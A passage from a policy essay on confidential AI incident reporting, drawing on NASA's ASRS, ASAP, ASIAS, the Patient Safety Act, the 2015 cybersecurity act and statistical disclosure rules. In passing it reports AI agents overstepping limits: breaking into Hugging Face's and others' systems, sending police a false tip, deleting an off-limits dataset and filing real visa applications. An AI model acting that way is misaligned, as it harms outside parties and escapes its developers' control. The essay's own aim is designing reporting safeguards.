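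Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, perhaps because engine damage is hard to overlook. Most ASRS reports describe events that leave no damage, such as a misheard radio call, so they are better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is.

### Airlines' own programmes

An AI developer is more like an airline than a pilot, and airlines have their own reporting programs. In one of these, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their airline. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee with one representative each from the FAA, the airline and the union reviews every report. If all three accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee works out how to prevent a repeat. If they reject it, the employee may face enforcement.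 Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, companies will not use accepted reports to discipline employees.

The regulator is therefore present when the committee discusses the report, an arrangement pilots refused to accept in 1975. ASAP depends on an agreement about what the FAA may do with the information, and on a union with a vote. NASA's paper lists other weaknesses. Employees may be less candid with their employer, the airline may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad, and other airlines learn nothing unless it shares them. Around 2002, when NASA wrote the paper, most airlines with such a programme did share their reports with the ASRS.

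Many airlines also routinely search the data from their aircraft's flight recorders for anything unusual, such as a steep approach. This does not depend on a pilot noticing a problem or choosing to report it.

Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has pooled employees' reports and flight data across companies. The FAA pays for the programme, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article from the business-aviation association NBAA, calls MITRE a "trusted third party". According to the FAA (2021), ASIAS began with only a few airlines, manufacturers, and government and union representatives. Before expanding the programme, they and MITRE agreed on governance, how to convert each company's data and what to remove from it. About eleven years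 after the launch, Mark counted 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities in *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing*.

MITRE's analysts can query the data only under agreements with the companies that supply it. ASIAS says its executive board of government and industry members must authorise the analyses. These may be studies of a particular question, checks on known risks, searches for new risks or tests of whether a safety measure worked. The board has since grown into a wider body, the US Aerospace Safety Team, whose participants include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA, according to the Federal Register (2025). An airline gets the pooled findings and can compare itself with the industry. NBAA recommends this to operators too small to learn much from their own data.

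| | ASRS | ASAP | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation | An airline's employees | Airlines and other operators |
| Who holds the raw reports | NASA and its contractor, until they destroy them | The airline | MITRE |
| What the FAA sees | De-identified reports and alerts; named reports of crimes and accidents | Reports that come before the committee | Results of analyses the board has authorised |
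| What others see | A public database and newsletter | Whatever the airline passes on | Pooled findings and comparisons, for participants |

### Has it made flying safer?

NASA credits the ASRS with contributing to several well-known reforms, including the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle conversation at critical stages of a flight. Billings reports that the ASRS issued 130 alerts in its first quarter, that the FAA and others responded to 108, and that action was under way on 70. Some of these hazards might have come to light without the ASRS.

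Nobody has shown how many accidents the reports prevented. Reynard thinks it reasonable to say that the system has saved lives, but concedes that it is "impossible to document a non-event". The crash of Flight 514 also led the FAA to order airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which, the Flight Safety Foundation notes, received credit for a large fall in the number of aircraft flying into terrain. The effect of the reporting system is therefore hard to separate from that of the warning systems.

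ASIAS ought to give better evidence, because flight recorders run whether or not anyone files a report. Analysts can compare, for example, the share of unstable approaches before and after a change in procedure. An official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation says that the FAA uses the data to check whether its safety measures work as intended. The same article mentions an industry aim of halving the 2010 level of risk by 2025. That aim is not evidence that risk fell, and even a fall would not show how much data sharing contributed.

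### The parts of a firewall, and how each can fail

Aviation's firewall depends first on a custodian that has no power over the people who report, and it helps if the custodian sells them nothing. The regulation on use immunity names NASA as the recipient rather than "a third party", which Connell thinks helped to build trust. The FAA therefore cannot hand the reports to somebody else without rewriting the regulation. A custodian could still lose its neutrality by taking on new work. If an AI aggregator began selling safety audits to its members, for instance, it would have a reason to go easy on its customers and unfair insight into their problems. Accascina finds no counterpart to NASA in SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI incidents.

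Limits on use matter because information leaks even from a good custodian. They fail when they bind too few people. The use-immunity regulation restrains the FAA but not courts or private plaintiffs, and restraining them would take a statute. Limits can also change after people have relied on them, as the waiver did in 1979. And a regulator could read a de-identified report, guess where to look and collect its own evidence. The ban on using "derived" information is meant to prevent this, but a pilot might struggle to prove that it had happened.

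Most of the people who handle ASRS reports do not work for NASA. In 2018 the staff were 28 employees of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, working in the company's own offices, and some of those who screened incoming reports were student pilots. Any of them could have leaked a name. The FAA states that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management, but the FAA has an interest in the system's reputation and would not know about a leak that nobody traced. Even so, decades of operation and more than two million reports without a known breach are reassuring.

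Deletion probably helps keep reporters' identities confidential. Because NASA returns the identification strips and destroys the original reports, an intruder would find names only on reports still in process, and a lawyer looking for the names a year later would find none. But analysts can't go back to a reporter when a pattern emerges. This would be a bigger problem for an AI aggregator than it is for NASA, because the aggregator might understand an odd failure only after a second firm reported something similar, and by then it could have deleted the first firm's logs. It could keep the logs for a fixed period, such as 90 days after its last question, or return them to the firm on condition that the firm preserves them.

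Removing names does not de-identify a report when the event itself is distinctive. The ASRS can publish an account of a missed radio call at Airport ZZZ because thousands of pilots might have written it. A report of blinding glare from the mirrors at a desert solar plant reveals the location, though not the pilot. A notice that is safe when the aggregator publishes it may also become easy to trace a week later, when a victim or a journalist describes the same event.

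Committees of users oversee both systems. NASA meets twice a year with an advisory committee drawn from the aviation community and consults it before changing a policy. NASA's paper attributes much of the system's acceptance to committee members who vouched for it in their unions. But the ASIAS board decides which analyses go ahead, so in principle it could reject an analysis that would embarrass most of its members. Adding outside members or publishing a list of rejected analyses would make that harder.

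The FAA cannot demand the names of people who file reports with the ASRS. Its remaining hold over the system is funding, which it could restrict. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, although the ASRS broke its record for reports almost every year. NASA now puts the cost of the processing contract at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. In the system's first quarter of operation, staff issued one alert for every 11 reports, compared with about one for every 600 between 2014 and 2023. Duplicate reports and the disappearance of the most obvious hazards could explain much of this decline, but so could a shortage of people to read the reports.

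A small scheme can cost more per report. NASA runs a similar system for US railways and expects about 4,000 reports a year at about the same total cost, or $750 each. An AI aggregator with a few hundred reports could cost thousands of dollars per report. If three or four large developers paid most of the bill, each would have influence over what the aggregator published because it could threaten to leave.

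### Would it work for AI developers?

The FAA could offer to waive penalties that mattered to pilots, because it had the power to fine them and suspend their certificates. No US agency licenses AI developers, so a regulator would have much less to waive, and it cannot waive a lawsuit or prevent the loss of a customer. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the break-ins of summer 2026.

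Flores also points out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot files a report, while the public learned of most AI incidents only when companies chose to speak. This weakens the incentive more than it might seem. Suppose a regulator could impose a penalty W for an incident and agreed to waive it for firms that report. The waiver only helps a firm if the incident would have surfaced anyway, so it adds qW to the benefit side of the decision rule:

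B + q(S + W) > λD + h

In the hypothetical case of a serious failure that stayed inside the firm, reporting cost the firm $0.22m more than it gained, and the chance of discovery was 10%. The firm would report only if the waived penalty exceeded $2.2m. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the waived penalty would have to exceed $40m, partly because the expected penalty for concealment would also be smaller. Pilots report under a system in which the chance of discovery is often high.

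Aviation's exclusions might also turn away the reports an AI scheme most needs. The ASRS does not protect reports of crimes or accidents, but it loses little because other agencies investigate those. Several of the AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to other organisations' computers. A developer whose agent broke in unprompted may not have committed a crime, but its lawyers could hardly promise that no prosecutor would treat it as one. Excluding only acts that someone at the firm intended would let the scheme keep most of these reports.

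The ten-day limit would transfer better. An older version of the FAA's circular counted the ten days from the violation. Under that rule, Anthropic would have missed the deadline for reporting its false tip to the Philadelphia police by more than two months, because it took 72 days to find the tip. The current version also allows ten days from when the person knew or *should have known* of the violation. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding the tip, so a report to an aggregator on the same day would just have been in time, unless somebody argued that Anthropic should have looked sooner. This wording gives firms a reason to search their logs, because a firm that never looks could lose its protection.

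The hardest design problem is that there are so few leading AI developers that readers could guess which one a report describes. If 47 airlines are equally likely to have had an incident, a reader has a 2% chance of guessing the right one. With five developers the chance is 20%, and if only two of them run the kind of test described, it is 50%. People who regularly use competing models might guess more accurately by recognizing how an agent behaved. An employee who reported alone could also be identified, because perhaps a dozen people at the firm knew about the failure, and the employer could list them.

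An aggregator can reduce this risk by publishing the lesson but not the details of the event. For the Anthropic model that filed visa applications on a real government site, a warning might read: "If a practice copy of a website fails to load, agents may use the live site. Block it before the test." Other developers could act on that without learning whose agent did it, how many forms it filed or which government received them. But such a warning contains less than an ASRS record, which lets readers judge the reporter's reasoning. The aggregator could publish more detail if it waited until two or three firms had reported the same failure, but other firms would remain exposed in the meantime.

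ASIAS is a better starting point than the ASRS for reporting by AI companies rather than individuals. It also began with a handful of members, and the logs that AI agents leave are a close equivalent of the flight data it pools. A program could search those logs inside each firm for a short list of agreed events, such as an agent contacting a system outside its test, and send the aggregator only the matches. That would catch incidents that no engineer had noticed or thought worth reporting. The developers would first have to agree on what counts as a match and make their logs comparable, just as the first airlines in ASIAS had to agree on how to convert their data. They would also need a custodian that all of them trusted. With so few members, the data would have a large gap if one large developer refused to take part.

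## Legal protection for what is reported

Even an aggregator that every developer trusted could receive a subpoena. It can promise in a contract to keep reports secret, but the contract doesn't bind judges or regulators, because they aren't parties to it.

### What a contract cannot stop

Suppose an AI agent damages another company's systems and the victim sues the developer. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, the developer has to produce its copy of the incident report it sent to the aggregator. The victim can also subpoena the aggregator, even though the aggregator isn't being sued. A judge may restrict who reads the report, but will not usually let the aggregator withhold it just because it promised confidentiality.

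Regulators can demand documents too. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can require them from a company it is investigating and from anyone else who holds relevant records. Freedom-of-information requests apply only to government bodies, so they don't cover a private aggregator's reports unless it passes them to an agency. The agency may refuse to release confidential business information, but the requester can challenge the refusal in court. Securities law requires a listed company to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, whatever the company has agreed with an aggregator.

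A contract can still forbid the aggregator from disclosing reports voluntarily, and require it to warn the firm about a subpoena so that the firm's lawyers can contest the subpoena. It can also require early deletion, which NASA practises, but an aggregator that has already received a subpoena must keep the documents the subpoena covers.

In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a policy memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argues that Congress should create a voluntary reporting hub by statute, because legislation could guarantee confidentiality. He observes that existing AI databases without such guarantees mostly hold incidents that made the news. This is true but weak evidence for his proposal, because their creators relied on news reports from the start and never had much to offer companies in return for confidential information.

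### Four kinds of protection

A statute can protect a reporting firm in four ways, each against a different danger. The case of an agent that breaks into another company's server illustrates these dangers.

- **Privilege** keeps the report out of court. The victim can still sue over the break-in but has to prove its case with other evidence.
- **Exemption from public-records law** prevents a journalist or a rival from getting the report from a government agency that holds a copy.
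- **Immunity from penalty** means that a regulator waives the fine for the break-in itself, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots.
- **Liability protection for sharing** stops people from suing the developer for having sent the report. Without it, a customer whose data appeared in the logs might claim a breach of privacy.

Lawmakers can grant any of these protections without the others. For example, a company may be protected from liability for sharing a report and still be fully liable for what the report describes.

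The earlier decision rule gives a rough idea of what each protection is worth. In the example of a serious internal failure, a leak would cost the firm $10m, and the firm would report only if the law cut that cost below $5.6m. Suppose $6m of the cost comes from lawsuits and $4m from lost customers and rivals' gains. A privilege that removed three-quarters of the lawsuit cost would reduce the total to $5.5m, just enough for the firm to report. Liability protection for sharing would save the firm much less, because most plaintiffs would sue over the failure itself, not over who had read a report on it.

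### Privilege in health care

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and asked Congress to protect reports of such errors. Many states already protected doctors' reviews of one another's work, but the rules varied and a hospital could lose the protection by sending a review outside the hospital. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a federal privilege for information that hospitals and other providers send to a patient safety organisation.

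A patient safety organisation is an aggregator that the federal health department has listed. To be listed, it must certify that improving patient safety is its main activity, that it has qualified staff and that it will work with more than one provider. Health insurers cannot run one, and bodies that license or regulate hospitals can do so only through a separate unit, under extra restrictions.

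The privilege covers "patient safety work product", meaning the reports, analyses and statements that a provider puts together for the organisation. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The chart records the dose and the treatment that followed. The nurse describes the mistake on an incident form, and a hospital team works out that two vials looked alike. The form and the analysis can be work product, but the chart cannot, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy. The act excludes original medical and billing records and anything else that exists separately from the reporting system.

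A federal rule issued in 2008 protects information before it leaves the hospital, starting when staff enter it in a designated internal system and record that they intend to send it to the organisation. They can remove an item before sending it, for example, because a state agency wants it, but the item then loses its protection. This lets a team write candidly from the first day and finish its analysis before sending it.

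Litigants and regulators normally cannot obtain the protected material, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information law. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form may be fined. Hospitals may not punish staff for reporting in good faith. The material can be used in a criminal case only if a judge first examines it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The act does not make the hospital immune from lawsuits over the overdose.

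The organisation studies the reports and advises the hospital. It can also convert them to a standard set of fields, the Common Formats, and send them to a national privacy centre. The centre removes identifying details and passes the data to the Network of Patient Safety Databases. A federal research agency then uses the network's data to publish national patterns. An AI scheme could copy this two-level design. Developers that distrusted one aggregator could join another, and a central body could still pool the results if all the aggregators used the same form.

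### Where the courts drew the line

The privilege worked as intended for the pharmacy chain Walgreens. An Illinois regulator investigating three pharmacists subpoenaed the company's reports on their medication errors. In 2012 a state appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena because Walgreens had prepared the reports for a patient safety organisation and sent them to it.

Courts gave hospitals' incident reports less protection where state law required hospitals to keep them anyway. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a patient who had died after spinal surgery sought a nurse's report on the operation. The hospital had kept it in its protected system, but the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required in such reports. The court softened that rule two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. It held that a hospital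 that meets its state requirements can keep other material in the protected system, and that if the hospital has not met them, a judge can separate the required information from the rest.

Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's supreme court ordered a hospital to hand over reports that Florida law required it to make, even though the hospital had put them in its protected system. The federal health department had similarly told providers in guidance the year before that records they create to meet an outside obligation are not work product.

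AI developers would face the same problem as governments introduced mandatory incident reporting. A developer could not make a compulsory report confidential by sending a second copy to an aggregator. It would have to keep the facts a regulator required in one file and its voluntary analysis in another, and its engineers would have to know from the start which file they were writing in. The voluntary file could still cover a lot if the mandate were limited to severe harm, but a broad mandate might leave very little to put in it.

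### What hospitals got from it

About ten years after the first organisations were listed, the health department's inspector general found in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one. Of those hospitals, 97% considered the arrangement valuable, 80% said feedback had helped them prevent further events, and 72% said it had helped them understand causes.

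These are hospitals' own opinions, and those that saw no value in the service had presumably left or never joined. The privilege may also not be the only reason hospitals participate. Since 2017, larger hospitals that want contracts with insurers on the federal health-insurance marketplaces have had to work with a patient safety organisation or show that they do something comparable. The inspector general also found that uncertainty about the legal protection was an obstacle, which is understandable given what happened in Kentucky and Florida.

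The national database, which opened only in June 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the act, did worse than the individual organisations. One reason was that many hospitals did not record events in the Common Formats, so the organisations they reported to had little they could submit. The inspector general recommended accepting other formats as well. Many hospitals had shared reports with an organisation they had chosen because the reports would be privileged, but privilege could not make the reports comparable.

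### The cybersecurity act of 2015

Congress took a different approach to computer security in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015). The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. Indicators are facts about attacks, such as the address from which an intruder connects.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things. They include:

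- suspicious probing of a system;
- a weakness in its security, or a method of exploiting one;
- a way to trick legitimate users into letting an intruder in;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data.

The U.S. Code allows a company to share these indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as it does so to protect computer systems or the information on them. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Recipients must follow any lawful restrictions the sender attaches, so a company could let an aggregator use a report for a warning but forbid it to pass on the report's text.

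Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the act. A company that sends an indicator electronically to the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's designated channel to get this protection. The antitrust clause allows private companies to exchange indicators, or to help one another against threats, without violating antitrust law. It does not allow them to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

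Indicators held by the federal government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold them "without discretion". State and local records laws do not apply to them either. A company that gives an indicator to the federal government keeps any privilege or trade-secret protection it already had.

| Protection | Patient safety act of 2005 | Cybersecurity act of 2015 |
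|---|---|---|
| Privilege against use in court | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Creates none, but sharing with the federal government does not waive an existing one |
| Exemption from public-records law | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity from penalty for the event | No | No, though it limits how regulators may use indicators |
| Liability protection for sharing | Lets providers share patients' data with the organisation under privacy law | Yes, including an antitrust exemption |

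The gap in the first row would affect an AI aggregator outside government, because the rule against waiver covers only what companies give the federal government. If a developer's lawyers analyzed a failure and the developer sent the analysis to the aggregator, the analysis might lose its attorney-client privilege.

### Protection does not guarantee sharing

The act also required the Department of Homeland Security to accept indicators in real time and distribute them to other agencies. The department does this through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets participants' computers exchange indicators in a standard format. The number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the department's inspector general in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024).

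The law had not changed in those years, so weaker protection cannot explain the fall. The inspector general attributed much of it to one important federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving data into the service. The number somewhat overstates the loss, because a single attack can produce thousands of indicators and many are of little use. Still, the scheme depended heavily on one contributor, and an AI aggregator with five members would have the same weakness.

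### Would it cover an AI agent's own misconduct?

The U.S. Code broadly defines a cybersecurity threat as an action taken through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the system's security or the information on it. The definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent's break-in could qualify, but many other AI incidents probably could not.

| What the developer would report | Within the definitions? | Why |
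|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Mostly | The methods, the weaknesses and the harm all count, but details of the agents' training may not be "necessary" to describe the threat |
| An agent deleted a dataset that was off limits | Unclear | It made information unavailable, but lawyers could dispute whether breaking an instruction is "unauthorized" if the agent had permission to delete files |
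| Anthropic's model sent police a false tip | Probably not | It filled in a public form and defeated no security control |
| A chatbot gave dangerous medical advice | No | It threatened a person's health, not a computer system |
| A firm used a certain number of chip-hours last quarter | No | The figure describes no threat |

Even for break-ins, the act is a poor fit because Congress designed it for victims. A bank that reports an attack on its own network has usually done nothing wrong, but an AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent is in the attacker's position, where several of the protections don't apply.

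The liability clause bars only lawsuits over sharing the report, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the break-in. The limit on regulators protects only "lawful activities", which may not include breaking into someone else's server. Regulators may use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules. Federal agencies may use them to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the main federal anti-hacking law, so a developer that reported to the government could be supplying evidence against itself. Reporting only to a private aggregator would avoid handing the evidence directly to prosecutors, but they could still subpoena it.

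People who work on cybersecurity sharing are more optimistic about AI, though they mostly have other problems in mind. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange intelligence about attacks. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities.

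Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, recommend that companies sharing software flaws found by AI start with the 2015 act and turn to contracts and programme rules if its coverage is doubtful. That order makes sense for flaws, which clearly fit the act's definition. A developer reporting misconduct by its own agent would have to rely mostly on contracts and programme rules, and contracts have all the limits described above.

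### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 act had a ten-year term, which ended at the end of September 2025. It then lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. An extension on 12 November, described in Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), lasted until 30 January 2026. The act lapsed again for a few days before a law signed on 3 February renewed it until 30 September. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), this renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date.

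Public Law 119-103, a temporary funding law approved on 2 September 2026, extended the act again. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the new sunset as 11 December, and that date still stood in early December. On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan to fund the government after 11 December but would almost certainly need another temporary measure. The White House had proposed one lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). An extension of the act is not automatic, but recent funding laws have included one, so the next probably will too.

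Most of Congress seems to want a longer renewal. The House put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked Congress to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, which is different from protecting a developer that reports its own agent. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension and insists that any such extension include his amendment against government pressure on social-media companies. He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

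The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first lapse apparently had limited effect on sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. The test is fairly weak because companies with long-standing arrangements could expect Congress to renew the act and perhaps backdate the renewal. An AI aggregator would be a new organisation asking for unfamiliar data, so companies deciding whether to report to it would be more like the organisations that Daniel thinks may have held back.

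Government programmes can also depend on the act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups that warned in the summer of 2026 that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws discovered with AI. In November, a federal AI task force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but announced no new protection.

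Indicators shared before a sunset remain protected afterwards. An AI scheme would need the same rule, because an incident report could remain useful to a plaintiff for years. A law with no sunset would be better still, as would a sunset that required Congress to review the law without ending the protection.

### What victims and the public lose

Suppose an agent copies a small company's customer records without the company noticing. The developer reports this to an aggregator, learns how to prevent it and tells nobody else. Other developers benefit from the warning, but the company, still unaware, cannot warn its customers or sue. The 2015 act would not help, because it creates no duty to warn anyone on the basis of a shared indicator. Anthropic's unnoticed break-ins showed that this danger is realistic.

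The public also has a claim to the reported information. If a developer advertises its agents as safe while reporting incidents involving them to the aggregator every week, customers and voters are judging the company on false information. Lawyers could also use confidentiality to hide evidence by routing every embarrassing document through the reporting system.

Supporters of confidential reporting usually reply that a law can protect the report and leave the underlying facts open. The Patient Safety Act does this by leaving the patient's medical record unprotected. A similar law for AI would keep the agent's logs, the messages it sent and the instructions it received available in a lawsuit, and make the firm's later analysis of the causes privileged. The plaintiff would be no worse off than if the firm had never written the analysis, and without protection the firm might not have written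 it.

That reply works where the victim knows what happened, but an AI developer's victims often do not. A patient knows which hospital treated them and can ask for the chart, while a company that never noticed a break-in has no reason to ask for anyone's logs. By the time it learns of the break-in, the developer may have deleted the logs. A law could therefore protect a report only if the firm preserves the original logs and notifies any outsider whose systems or data the agent affected. Firms would then face some of the lawsuits that keep them silent now, so the condition would deter some reports. It would deter few reports of near misses and purely internal failures, because these have no outside victim to notify.

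Another reply is to exclude serious harm from protection, as aviation's reporting system excludes accidents, which investigators examine anyway. But if a serious AI failure is invisible from outside, nobody outside the firm may learn of it under this rule. Firms would also have a reason to describe serious events as minor. A better rule might require firms to report the facts of serious harm to a regulator but still protect their voluntary analysis, which is roughly the position the Kentucky court reached.

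Lawmakers could also limit how long reports stay secret. The right period is hard to choose for incident reports because victims often have only two or three years to sue. If reports became public after one year, plaintiffs could use them, so firms would write them cautiously. Waiting ten years would usually make them too late for victims to use in court, unless the time for suing began only when the victim learned of the harm. A limit on secrecy works much better for compute figures, because a rival gains little from knowing how a competitor divided its chips several years ago, and researchers could use the old figures to check the published totals.

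## Publishing totals without exposing a firm

Even if a law keeps a firm's report out of court, a rival may be able to work out the firm's figures from the totals that the aggregator publishes. If only two firms report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Statistical offices have long had this problem, because they publish totals for industries in which a few companies do most of the business. Their manuals contain rules for deciding which totals are safe to publish.

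Those rules protect the aggregator's output, but they still let the aggregator see every firm's figure, which some AI developers might not accept. Cryptography and special hardware can protect the input too, by computing the total without letting anyone read the individual figures.

### Which totals are safe

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors to each total. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual from European statistical offices, gives three as the usual minimum. British official statisticians often need five. A 1947 law forbids them to reveal how many businesses reported if there were fewer than five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). Competition law adds further conditions.

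A total with many contributors can still expose a firm if that firm is far larger than the rest. In an example from the handbook, 51 mining companies work in a region and one has 99% of the turnover, so the regional total is almost equal to that company's figure. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe to publish if its n largest contributors supply more than k% of it. With n = 2 and k = 90, for example, the aggregator could not publish a total if two firms supplied 91% of it.

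The p% rule is based on what the second-largest contributor could work out about the largest. Call the total X and the two largest contributions x1 and x2. The total is unsafe if

X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The second-largest firm can subtract its own figure, x2, from the total, X, and the largest firm's figure cannot be higher than the remainder, X − x2. This ceiling is too high by the amount the smaller firms contributed, so it is close to the true figure if they contributed little. No other contributor acting alone can get a closer estimate of any firm's figure, so a total that is safe from the second-largest firm is also safe from each of the others.

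British statisticians typically choose a p between 5 and 25. The table applies p = 15 to five invented AI developers, first to all their chips and then to the chips they use for one purpose, such as automated experiments.

| | All uses | Automated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 400 | 90 |
| Firm B | 300 | 20 |
| Firms C, D and E | 150, 100 and 50 | 5, 3 and 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 |
| B's ceiling for A | 700 | 100 |
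| Total minus A and B | 300 | 10 |
| 15% of A's figure | 60 | 13.5 |
| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

From the overall total, B learns only that A has at most 700 units, which is 75% above the true figure. From the total for experiments, B learns that A uses at most 100 units, which is 11% above the true figure. Both totals have five contributors, so a rule requiring at least three or five contributors would have let the aggregator publish both.

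A dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 90 would give the same results here, because A and B supply 70% of the overall total and 92% of the total for experiments. But Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule. They show that a dominance rule for the two largest firms blocks some totals unnecessarily, and that a rule for the largest firm alone can miss serious leaks. For example, if a total of 100 included contributions of 50 and 49, no firm would come near 90% of it, but the firm with 49 could subtract its own figure and learn that its rival contributed at most 51.

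A firm can also waive its protection. If A agreed to let the aggregator publish the total for experiments, the rule would only have to protect the other firms. The largest of these is B, and the 10 units left after subtracting A and B are well over 15% of B's 20, so the aggregator could publish the total. However, the waiver would give A's closest rival a good estimate of A's figure.

### What rivals know already

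The p% rule assumes that each contributor knows only its own figure. If B, C and D shared their figures, they could subtract their combined 550 from the overall total of 1,000 and put A at no more than 450, which is within 12.5% of the true figure. Open collusion like this is probably rare, but a single outsider may already know several firms' figures. The handbook gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the companies in a total. A cloud provider that rents chips to several AI developers would have similar knowledge.

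Public estimates are a bigger worry for AI compute, because analysts regularly publish them. Suppose B can estimate the combined figure for C, D and E to within 10%, which puts it between 270 and 330 units. B subtracts this estimate and its own 300 units from the total, and concludes that A has between 370 and 430. That range is within 7.5% of A's true figure of 400, even though the total easily passed the test.

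Statisticians have an extended version of the rule for this situation. If the second-largest firm can estimate the smaller firms' combined figure to within q%, the total is unsafe when

X − x1 − x2 < (p/q) × x1

With p = 15 and q = 10, the smaller firms would need a combined total of at least 600 units to protect A, but they have only 300. As public estimates improve, an aggregator can safely publish fewer totals. The number would also fall if some developers listed their shares and had to publish their spending in more detail.

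The aggregator also has to count contributors by owner. If three subsidiaries of one company report separately, a total may appear to have three contributors when it has only one.

Both manuals tell statisticians to keep p secret. Suppose C, D and E used 14 units for experiments instead of 10, making the total 124, which is just safe to publish at p = 15. B could subtract its own 20 and conclude that A used at most 104. If B also knew that p was 15, it could infer that the smaller firms' combined use was at least 15% of A's, so A used at most 104/1.15, or 90.4, just above the true figure of 90. Members of a new scheme will want to know exactly how it protects them. The aggregator could not safely tell them p, but an outside auditor could check the rule on their behalf.

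### When a firm joins or leaves

Two totals that are each safe to publish can together reveal one firm's data. In an example from the British guidance, an agency publishes the turnover of a whole industry, and then someone requests the turnover of all but one business in that industry. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the missing business's turnover. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing, and the Government Analysis Function warns that leaving unsafe figures out of a table does not generally prevent it.

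An AI aggregator would face this problem every time its membership changed. Suppose the five firms have 1,000 units in one quarter, a sixth firm joins, and the next total is 1,180. Rivals who think the original five grew by 8% to 12% would estimate that those firms now have 1,080 to 1,120 units and that the newcomer has 60 to 100. If the aggregator also published that quarter's total without the newcomer, perhaps to help researchers compare the same firms over time, rivals could subtract one total from the other to get the newcomer's exact figure. A correction to an old total could also reveal the size of one firm's mistake.

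Departures can also expose the firms that stay. If C and D left, the remaining firms would have 400, 300 and 50 units. Subtracting the largest two leaves 50, less than the 60 needed, so the aggregator would have to stop publishing the total. C and D had only a quarter of the chips, but their figures helped to hide A's. The largest developers therefore benefit from having small ones in the scheme, and might reasonably pay the small firms' fees.

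One way to reduce the problem is to wait until at least two firms have joined or left before changing the published membership, though two newcomers could still work out each other's figures. Another is to publish quarterly growth instead of totals, counting only firms that reported in both the current and previous quarters. If the five original firms grew from 1,000 to 1,100 units and the newcomer reported 80, the aggregator would publish growth of 10% rather than a total of 1,180. The newcomer's figures would first count in the following quarter, when the aggregator would publish the combined growth of all six firms.

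### What the remedies cost

The aggregator has several ways to protect A from the unsafe total of 120 for experiments, and all of them give readers less information.

| Remedy | What the aggregator publishes | What B can infer about A | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
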